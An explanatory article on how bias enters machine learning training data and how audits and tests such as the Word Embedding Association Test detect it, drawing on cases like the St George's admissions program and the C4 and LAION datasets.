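# Kinds of bias in machine learning training data and how testing uncovers them

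## How bias gets into training data and when it can be seen

Machine learning builds software from examples. A bank that wants to sort loan applications can collect past applications and the outcome of each loan, then let an algorithm work out a rule that reproduces those outcomes, rather than writing the rules by hand. The examples are the training data, and the resulting rule is the model. Training data is biased when a systematic skew in it pushes the model's errors in a particular direction or leads the model to treat some people worse than others. Some of these skews can be found by counting the examples, but others are found only when somebody runs a test, which may happen years after the model went into use.

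An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first round of selection. In that round, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of the school's 2,500 yearly applicants based only on their written forms. Franglen studied how his colleagues graded the forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results matched theirs 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

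The program had also picked up the assessors' prejudices. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports the findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants with non-European names then had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview this way. In a written answer, *St George's Medical School* (Hansard, 1988), a minister said that the school had accepted the allegations and revised its procedures.

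### Features, labels and proxies

Franglen did by hand what a learning algorithm does automatically. Each application form was one example. Its features were the facts that the program could use, such as the academic record or the surname, and its label was the answer attached to it, in this case the panel's grade. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the usual training procedure as a search for the function *f* that makes the following total as small as possible:

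L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example *i*, and yᵢ for its label. The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are fair, or even correct. If the assessors marked women down, a function that also marks women down will have a smaller total error than one that doesn't, so the search will end up closer to the function that marks them down.

This is why the 90 to 95% agreement was poor evidence. It measured how faithfully the program copied the panel, and a perfect copy of a prejudiced panel would have scored 100%. The standard check in machine learning, in which developers hold back part of the dataset and see how well the model predicts its labels, has the same weakness. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) point out in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that this check cannot reveal a skewed sample, because the held-back part comes from the same sample.

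A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for another one. At St George's, surname and birthplace stood in for race. The panel's grade was a less obvious proxy, standing in for whether an applicant would make a good doctor. Nobody can look that up, so the program predicted what the assessors would think of the form. Proxies are also why deleting a sensitive column from a dataset often achieves little. Hellström and colleagues mention area code and hairstyle as features that could carry information about race into a model that never receives it directly.

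### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias means systematic error, which, unlike random error, does not shrink as the sample grows. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) use the word strictly in this sense in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*. They therefore do not count a real, correctly measured difference between two populations as a bias, however unfair it may be to the people concerned.

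The social sense is unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups of people, and on that understanding accurate data can be badly biased. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, gave the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. A page of results with one woman in twenty would therefore match the world, and a statistician would have no complaint. Whether it would be acceptable depends on what one thinks search results are for, and more careful measurement won't settle that. (Google had in fact changed its results to show more women.)

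In some cases, the pictures in the training data are wrong. Many stereotypes may have some basis in fact, but those about age can at least be checked against a census.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos with US Census data. Across occupations, the women in them looked younger than the men, although the census shows no systematic age gap between men and women at work. A model that learns from those pictures learns something both false and demeaning. Data can also be statistically biased without wronging anyone, as when every object in a photo collection sits in the middle of the frame.

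(Machine learning has a third use of the word, which causes some confusion. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, so every algorithm has to favour some over others, and in 1980 Tom Mitchell named that preference "bias". No algorithm can learn without it.)

### Where bias comes from

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential classification of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias comes from the design and limits of the system, and emergent bias appears once people use the system in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, a 2021 expansion of their earlier paper, describes seven sources arranged along the life of a system. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people produce the data. The other four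 (aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias) arise later, when developers build and test the model and when others put it to use.

Accurate records can bring past inequality into training data. Google's teaching material for developers describes a city housing dataset from the 1960s whose home prices reflect that decade's discriminatory lending.

Training data can also contain little or nothing about some groups. Street Bump, a phone app that Hellström and colleagues discuss, used the phone's motion sensor to report road damage to the city. Where few people own smartphones, few reports come in, and the roads appear to be in better condition than they are. Even a sample that accurately reflects the population can include few members of a small group. Suresh and Guttag note that if pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has less data about them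 to learn from.

Labels may measure the wrong thing. Models that predict reoffending commonly use arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Using cost as a proxy for illness causes a similar problem in medicine. Annotators, who are paid to label data by hand, also bring their own prejudices or ignorance to the labels. Suresh and Guttag describe how Patton and colleagues hired people from the community to interpret tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases that an outside annotator could easily have labelled as threats turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper.

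Filtering is a less familiar way for bias to enter training data. Large language models learn to predict and produce text from very large collections of documents. To improve this data, developers often keep only the documents that an automatic classifier rates as high in quality. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* with CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences, one stereotyped and one not. A score of 50% means that the model leans neither way, and a higher score means that it favours the stereotype. Keeping the top tenth of documents raised the score by 3.70 percentage points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. The fall may be noise, because changing only the random starting conditions in a separate set of smaller models gave a standard deviation of 1.21 points. The rise is harder to dismiss as noise.

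Finally, bias can come from accidents in how data is collected. Barocas and colleagues retell the case of a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It wrongly treated patients with asthma as safe to send home. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care. The error involved no prejudice or mislabelling. Shortcuts, such as recognising a snowmobile by the snow around it, often begin with a similar accident.

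How bias enters the data determines how to fix it. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women, and who fixes it by adding more records of women. The researcher's colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women poorly, but it doesn't help because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice.

### Obvious, discovered and hidden

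A second classification sorts biases by whether people know about them, which their origin does not show. This classification is provisional and has no particular authority. An obvious bias is one that people can see by counting or reading the data when they collect it. A discovered bias was not visible then, but a test has since revealed it. A hidden bias is present, but no test has revealed it yet.

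ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, has a geographic bias that is easy to find by counting its images by country. About 45% come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

The classes describe the state of people's knowledge, so a bias can change class while otherwise staying the same. At St George's, this happened in a few minutes. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office in November 1986 and seeing an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the first version would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point gap matches the Commission's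 figures as IEEE Spectrum gives them, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being female, although IEEE Spectrum describes these as points taken off.

Calling a bias "hidden" or "discovered" is only clear if we say who knew about it. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, and a manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and "saw nothing wrong". In IEEE Spectrum's account, staff who reviewed it noticed the rules about names and birthplaces but accepted Franglen's assurance that the effect would be marginal. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school maintained no review had ever raised the matter. These accounts don't fit together well, but whichever is right, a few people knew about the rules while the school as a whole went on using them.

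A simple count of students had made things worse by reassuring people. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's hardly seemed to discriminate. Younge explains that many of these St George's students had the grades but entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Clearing was the route for 37% of the non-white students and 11% of the white students. It would have been more useful to compare the race of applicants with the race of those interviewed, but nobody could do so because nobody recorded applicants' race. National monitoring began only in 1990.

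The difficulty is general. *Bias in the Machine* summarises the researcher Hooker's argument that to repair data, people must already know which sensitive attributes are responsible for the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Hidden biases fail the first condition by definition. Nobody can give a current example of one, because a bias that has been identified is no longer hidden. The evidence that hidden biases exist comes from past cases like this one.

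### Three places to test

Collier tested the program's outputs, and the Commission could also examine the rules inside it. If the school had recorded race, someone could have found the pattern in the assessors' old decisions before Franglen wrote any code. A tester of a modern system can likewise examine the data, what the model has learned from it, and what the model produces. The Word Embedding Association Test, for example, tests what a model has learned by measuring the lists of numbers it has learned to represent words.

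Yahia and colleagues tested all three in language models. For the data, they counted how often words appear together, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Researchers measured word associations in the training data, using a value that is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For each pair of benchmark sentences, they compared the associations in the stereotyped version with those in the other version, then checked which sentence the model rated as more probable. The two measurements were not positively correlated at the start of training, but they were from step 2,000 onward in both model families tested, after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This is consistent with models learning stereotypes along with ordinary word patterns, though a correlation can't prove it.

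The team used causal tracing to examine the models. They scrambled the model's representation of the group that a sentence mentions, which disrupts the cue for the stereotype, and then restored the original internal values at one position and layer at a time. If restoring a value brings back the original preference, that part of the model contributes to it. This method locates a bias within the model but does not identify the training text that caused it.

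An unequal output is even weaker evidence about the data. Barocas and colleagues observe that if white applicants receive job offers at a 20% higher rate than black applicants, the selection process may be biased, or the qualities the employer legitimately wants may be unevenly distributed among the applicants. An outsider without access to the model or its training data will struggle to tell which explanation is right. Design choices can also produce gaps. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which compressing a model widened the gap in performance on attributes that were rare in the data.

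Chance can also affect a model's bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten language models that shared the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44. Some categories in the team's benchmarks contain fewer than a hundred examples, so a handful of sentences can shift a score considerably. The appearance score of just one of the ten models would have been weak grounds for blaming the training data.

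Tracing a model's output back to its source takes an experiment. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports one on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Language models are typically pretrained on a mass of general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of instructions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on each model's instruction data, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, so pretraining mattered more. But the two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, also differ in size and design, so the result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

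To trace a bias to the training data, researchers have to change the data and hold everything else fixed. Yahia and colleagues did this with 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text. Removing Reddit from one mix brought the gender scores closer to 50% on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

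## Counting and reading the data before training

The easiest way to look for bias in a dataset is to inspect it before training a model on it. Reviewers can count the examples from each group, compare each group's share with its share of a reference population, count how often each label appears in each group, read a random sample, and record where the data came from. A spreadsheet is enough if the dataset is small and has a column for the group in question.

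### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to sort job applications. It has 1,000 old applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, each labeled with the recruiters' decision to interview or reject. If about half the people who apply for such jobs are women, the counts look fine, but the labels look problematic.

| Applicants | Applications | Interviews | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 500 | 200 | 40% |
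| All women | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Men with five years' experience | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Men with less | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Women with five years' experience | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Women with less | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The recruiters interviewed men at twice the rate of women, and a model that reproduces their decisions will tend to do the same. The lower four rows show how the gap arose. Recruiters interviewed 60% of experienced applicants and 10% of the rest, whatever their sex, but three times as many men as women had five years' experience. So the table shows no sign that recruiters treated equally experienced men and women differently, though it can't show whether the job requires that much experience. The top two rows could have been the same even if a gap had remained between equally experienced men and women.

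Splitting the data further soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no columns would divide these applications into 1,024 cells, with about one application in each.

The comparison with a reference population depends on choosing the right one, as the case of St George's showed. For English web pages, a natural reference is the world's English speakers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, tried this on C4, a collection of 365 million web documents behind language models such as T5. They looked up the host country of 175,000 random pages, and 51.3% were in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server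 in America. (The same kind of comparison exposes face datasets with too few darker-skinned women.)

Reading a random sample can turn up problems that nobody thought to count. How well it works depends on how common the problem is. If a share *p* of the examples has some fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* examples contains none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who reads 1,000 examples has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 3 in 1,000, and about a 98% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 40,000.

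### Writing down where the data came from

People often use datasets they did not collect, and they may not know what the data leaves out. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each dataset a datasheet, like the one that comes with every electronic component and lists its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's datasheet answers more than fifty questions, by the count in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They include which groups the dataset identifies and how large each one is, whether the sample represents the larger set it came from and how that was checked, who collected the data and what they were paid, and whether the raw data was kept alongside the cleaned version.

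Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because part of the purpose is to make the creators think while they can still make changes. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The company in the example could truthfully write "500 men, 500 women" without mentioning interview rates. Dataset Nutrition Labels, a more numerical format, would be more likely to expose the gap because they report how variables are distributed together as well as separately. Datasheets remain standard advice. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require one before adding any training dataset to their registries.

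### What inspection found in image collections

The 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in common use were selected from a collection of 14 million, which its creators sorted into 21,841 categories. They took the category names from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and then gathered matching pictures from search engines. The full collection had 2,832 categories for people. In 2009 the creators removed those marked as offensive or derogatory in WordNet, but many other offensive categories remained.

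Ten years later, some of the same researchers reviewed the categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked twelve graduate students to mark any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as a religion. The students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, and those they marked contained 600,040 images.

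Many of the remaining 1,239 categories had a less obvious problem, because a photograph can't show whether someone belongs to them. A search engine will still return pictures for a word like "philanthropist", and it favours the most distinctive ones. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume. An annotator can correctly confirm every one of those pictures, and the category as a whole will still be a stereotype. When Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how easily each word brought a picture to mind, only 158 categories scored at least 4 out of 5. Some of those were still odd choices, such as "daughter", which scored 5, presumably because people thought of their own.

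80 Million Tiny Images, another collection built on WordNet's nouns, had been available since 2006. In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* reported that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 of its 79.3 million images were labelled with one racial slur. That is about 1 in 40,000, so a random sample of 1,000 images would almost certainly have missed them. The creators withdrew the dataset and apologised. In a statement printed by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the images were too many and too small, at 32 by 32 pixels, for manual inspection to be reliable. That is a fair point about the images, but the worst problem was in the labels, and a search of the roughly 76,000 category names for known slurs would have found it at once.

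Prabhu and Birhane also counted the people in the smaller ImageNet, using software to find faces and estimate age and sex. They found 73,746 men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 women, with an average age of about 26. The exact figures are uncertain. In the training images, one program found 97,678 people and another found 132,201, partly because the second more often detected faces where there were none. Yang and colleagues had used crowdworkers for their own count because a face detector that works better on some groups than on others would distort the result.

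The LAION collections are larger still, and nobody chose their categories. LAION-400M pairs about 414 million web images with their alt text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the picture. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, noticed that its search page returned pornography for words as harmless as "aunty". Because the search engine might have caused this, they collected every caption that contained a given word and counted how many had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or the web address. The share was 34.1% of 34,516 captions for "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun".

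This was a rough measure. A plain string search for "hot" also matches "photo" and "hotel", and the published counts include no neutral word for comparison. LAION's automatic flag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the flag was unreliable. The images they had seen make that plausible, but false matches could explain some of the disagreement between the search and the flag.

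Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues followed with a more systematic audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023). They ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its larger successor, LAION-2B-en. The detector rated 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions as more likely than not to be hateful, targeted at a group, or aggressive. The sampling error on each figure is under 0.01 percentage points, so chance does not explain the rise.

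It is less clear that size itself was responsible, because LAION's creators also loosened their filtering for the larger collection. They kept only pairs that scored well on CLIP, a model that rates how closely a text matches an image, and they lowered the required score from 0.3 to 0.28. The detector is also fallible. It gave a hate score of 0.902 to a headline complaining that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which is partisan but not what many readers would call hate speech. The firmest practical lesson is to check captions as well as images. LAION's safety filter examined only the images, so it let through some extremely abusive captions that accompanied inoffensive pictures.

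More recently, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly the whole collection, using automatic classifiers to assign a perceived gender and race to almost 200 million pictured people. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. The paper also found that how often each gender appeared alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two models trained on such data, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, but it is much better evidence that skews in the data affect the finished model than a count of the data alone.

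### When cleaning adds a bias

The obvious response to such findings is to filter out the bad material. C4's creators deleted any document that contained a word on a blocklist originally drawn up to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. This removed about 30 million documents.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions to see what it had removed. They grouped 100,000 randomly chosen deleted documents into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

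They also estimated the dialect of each document, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates depend on the dialect model's guesses, and the groups differ greatly in size. African American English made up 0.07% of what remained, or roughly 250,000 documents. Still, the sevenfold difference between the African American and White-aligned rates is hard to attribute to misclassification alone. Part of the explanation is that a word list can't distinguish abuse from a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among themselves without giving offence.

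Filtering has since become stricter. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of a German language model cut 4.83 trillion words of web text to 0.94 trillion, and it describes blocklists of web addresses as common practice. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports keeping only the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language.

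An audit of a filter can use the same table as the hiring example, with "kept" and "discarded" as the labels. Several recent studies have done something like this:

- *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text and found that they removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.
- *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined African American Language and, like the earlier C4 study, found more of it in the text that C4's blocklist removed than in the text that stayed.
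- *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that filters and guardrails, which screen a finished model's inputs and outputs, disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the content that the training-data filters flagged.

These studies suggest that the mistakes are unevenly distributed, so losing some harmless pages may matter even though web text is plentiful.

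Quality filters also rely on a proxy, though they look more neutral than lists of rude words. Developers build one popular type by asking a large language model to grade some pages for educational value, then training a small classifier to predict the grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) presents evidence that such classifiers can give high scores for an encyclopaedic style instead. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that scored documents partly by their length. The effect disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad examples in its training data.

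Filtering may affect the finished model. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared filter scores for individual terms with how well a language model predicted sentences that used them. The model did worse on terms with low quality scores, but its performance was not significantly related to toxicity scores. For this kind of language, the supposedly neutral quality filter may do more harm than the toxicity filter. Yahia and colleagues found mixed results on quality filtering, so this finding may not generalise.

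### Groups that nobody recorded

Most of these counts relied on guesses about who belonged to which group. Web pages rarely include their authors' race or sex, and Dodge and colleagues counted dialects instead because they considered inferring those traits infeasible and ethically questionable. Group membership is not much easier to determine from photographs. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the perceived race of the people in 648 images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two labelers and averaged 0.638 between the labelers and the classifier. The classifier agreed with the labelers about as well as they agreed with each other, but the labelers often disagreed, and neither knew how the people in the images would describe themselves.

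An employer or a hospital can ask people for sensitive information such as their race, religion or health, but European data protection law tightly limits how it can be used. A company could therefore have good reason to avoid collecting the data it needs to check for discrimination. The EU's AI Act creates a duty to look for bias and makes an exception that lets companies use sensitive data to do so.

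The duty is in Article 10 and covers high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. Providers must also consider what the data is supposed to measure, which should lead them to consider proxies. Datasets have to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The Commission's summary omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound impossible to meet. The article sets no numerical threshold and names no particular test.

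The exception used to be in paragraph 5 of the same article, and many descriptions of the Act still place it there. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put the exception in a new Article 4a. A provider may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
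- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the provider applies up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The provider deletes it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

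The new article also opens this route to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, but it doesn't require them to test anything.

The duty to examine data does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exception is meant to be available earlier, so that companies can lawfully begin testing before the duty applies.

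### Patterns too thin to read

Even if every group is recorded, a modern training set is too large for anyone to read in full. One person reading a document a minute, day and night, would need nearly 700 years to finish C4. Reading a sample helps only with faults a reader can recognise on sight, and some biases are not visible in any single document.

Dodge and colleagues found a sentiment bias in C4 by first testing a model trained on it. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on T5, 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Nothing in the questions indicated the answer. The model's choices were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of 3.4 million such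 words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% of 1.2 million near "Arab".

The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove C4 caused the model's preference. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. About two-thirds of the emotional words near "Arab" were positive, so someone reading a few of those paragraphs at random would have little reason to suspect a bias. Counting revealed the difference, but only once the researchers knew which two groups to compare and had a list of positive and negative words to count.

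## The Word Embedding Association Test

Dodge and colleagues could count the words near "Jewish" and "Arab" because they had the text of C4. Many developers have only the word vectors that someone else's program learned from a text. Word vectors, also called word embeddings, are lists of numbers that represent words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a way to look for bias in these vectors. The paper, published in *Science*, found that vectors learned from ordinary web pages contained many of the associations that psychologists had measured in people.

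### Learning word vectors from neighbouring words

A program can learn a good deal about a word from the words around it. "Tulip" and "daffodil" both appear near "garden", "spring" and "bulb", so a program that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours will place the two words close together. It can do this without a dictionary or human labels.

The 2017 study used word vectors made with a method called GloVe. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) explain in *GloVe* that the program first counts how often each word appears near every other word. The useful information is in the ratios between these counts. In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The ratios were close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related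 to neither.

The program then looks for vectors that reproduce the counts. Each word *i* gets a vector wᵢ, a second vector w̃ᵢ for when it serves as a neighbour, and two adjusting constants, bᵢ and b̃ᵢ. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word *j* appears near word *i*. The dot between the two vectors means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The formula uses the same kind of squared error as ordinary training, with word counts in place of labels. The weight f gives less influence to rare pairs, whose counts are unreliable, and stops rising at 100 co-occurrences so that common words such as "the" don't dominate.

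The vectors are too small to store every count. The set that Caliskan and colleagues used has 2.2 million distinct words, which could form nearly 5 trillion ordered pairs, but only 300 numbers per word. To fit the counts reasonably well, the program has to use patterns that many words share. Two words can therefore be close together even if they rarely appear in the same sentence. The Stanford NLP Group, which distributes the vectors, lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" as "frogs", "toad" and then "litoria", a genus of tree frogs that few English speakers could name.

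"Close" usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. Length makes no difference, so (6, 8) gives the same results as (3, 4). A single cosine between two words has no obvious interpretation, and 0.3 doesn't mean "30% similar". WEAT uses only comparisons between cosines.

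### A test first designed for people

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz presented in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998). The IAT measures how easily people pair ideas, without asking for their opinions. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted words as fast as they could with two keys. In one round, flowers shared a key with pleasant words, and insects shared the other with unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swapped keys. The students took about 167 milliseconds longer per word, on average, when insects shared a key with pleasant words.

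Greenwald and colleagues summarised the result as an effect size, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across the students. It was 1.35 after a logarithmic adjustment to the times. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The researchers then used the same procedure to measure attitudes that people might not admit to, including attitudes to race.

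WEAT uses cosine similarity where the IAT uses reaction time. If people pair two ideas quickly, the vectors for the corresponding words should be close. Both tests compare four groups of words at once, because single words are unreliable (many have several meanings). In a blog post about the study, Bryson (2017) warns against reducing an IAT result to "people find flowers more pleasant than insects". The test shows only that people find one pair of groupings easier than the opposite pair, and the same caution applies to WEAT.

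### Calculating the result

WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. X and Y must be the same size. The first step is to find each target word's association, which is its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

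A positive value means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over y in Y

Suppose that X contains "rose" and "tulip", with associations of 0.2 and 0.1, and Y contains "flea" and "wasp", with −0.1 and −0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The sums are 0.3 and −0.3, so the statistic is 0.6.

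To judge whether 0.6 could be an accident, the test divides the same four words into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that do better than the real one:

p = Pr[ S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B) ]

Four words allow only six divisions:

| First set | Second set | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, tulip | flea, wasp | 0.6 |
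| rose, flea | tulip, wasp | 0.2 |
| rose, wasp | tulip, flea | 0 |
| tulip, flea | rose, wasp | 0 |
| tulip, wasp | rose, flea | −0.2 |
| flea, wasp | rose, tulip | −0.6 |

No division gives a value above 0.6, so the formula taken literally gives a p-value of 0, which would be absurd for four words. It makes more sense to count the real division too, as Caliskan and colleagues do when they describe the test in words. The p-value is then 1 in 6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with four words, however strong the bias. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Larger sets can produce very small p-values, because eight words in each set allow 12,870 divisions and 25 in each allow about 126 trillion.

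The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of all the associations:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / std-dev s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

In the example, the averages are 0.15 and −0.15, a difference of 0.3. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation for this formula. Here it is about 0.183, so *d* is about 1.64. The population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words instead of one less than that number, would give 1.90. The choice makes little difference for long lists of words.

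### Why the effect size stops at 2

An effect size of 1.64 would be very large in most psychology experiments, but it isn't unusual for WEAT. WEAT divides the gap between the two sets of target words by the spread of all the target words together, and that spread grows as the gap does.

This puts a ceiling on *d*. Call the difference between the two averages D. The sets are the same size, so each average lies D/2 from the overall average. If *v* is the average variance within the sets, then the variance of all the words together is:

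σ² = v + (D/2)²

Since *v* can't be negative, σ is at least D/2, so *d* = D/σ can't exceed 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves the same limit differently. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is slightly lower, at 1.73 for four words.

The IAT's effect size has no such limit. It was 2.30 for students in the 1998 experiment who did the easier pairing first, which is higher than WEAT can produce. The IAT also divides by variation between people, while WEAT divides by variation between words that a researcher chose. The thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore don't apply to WEAT.

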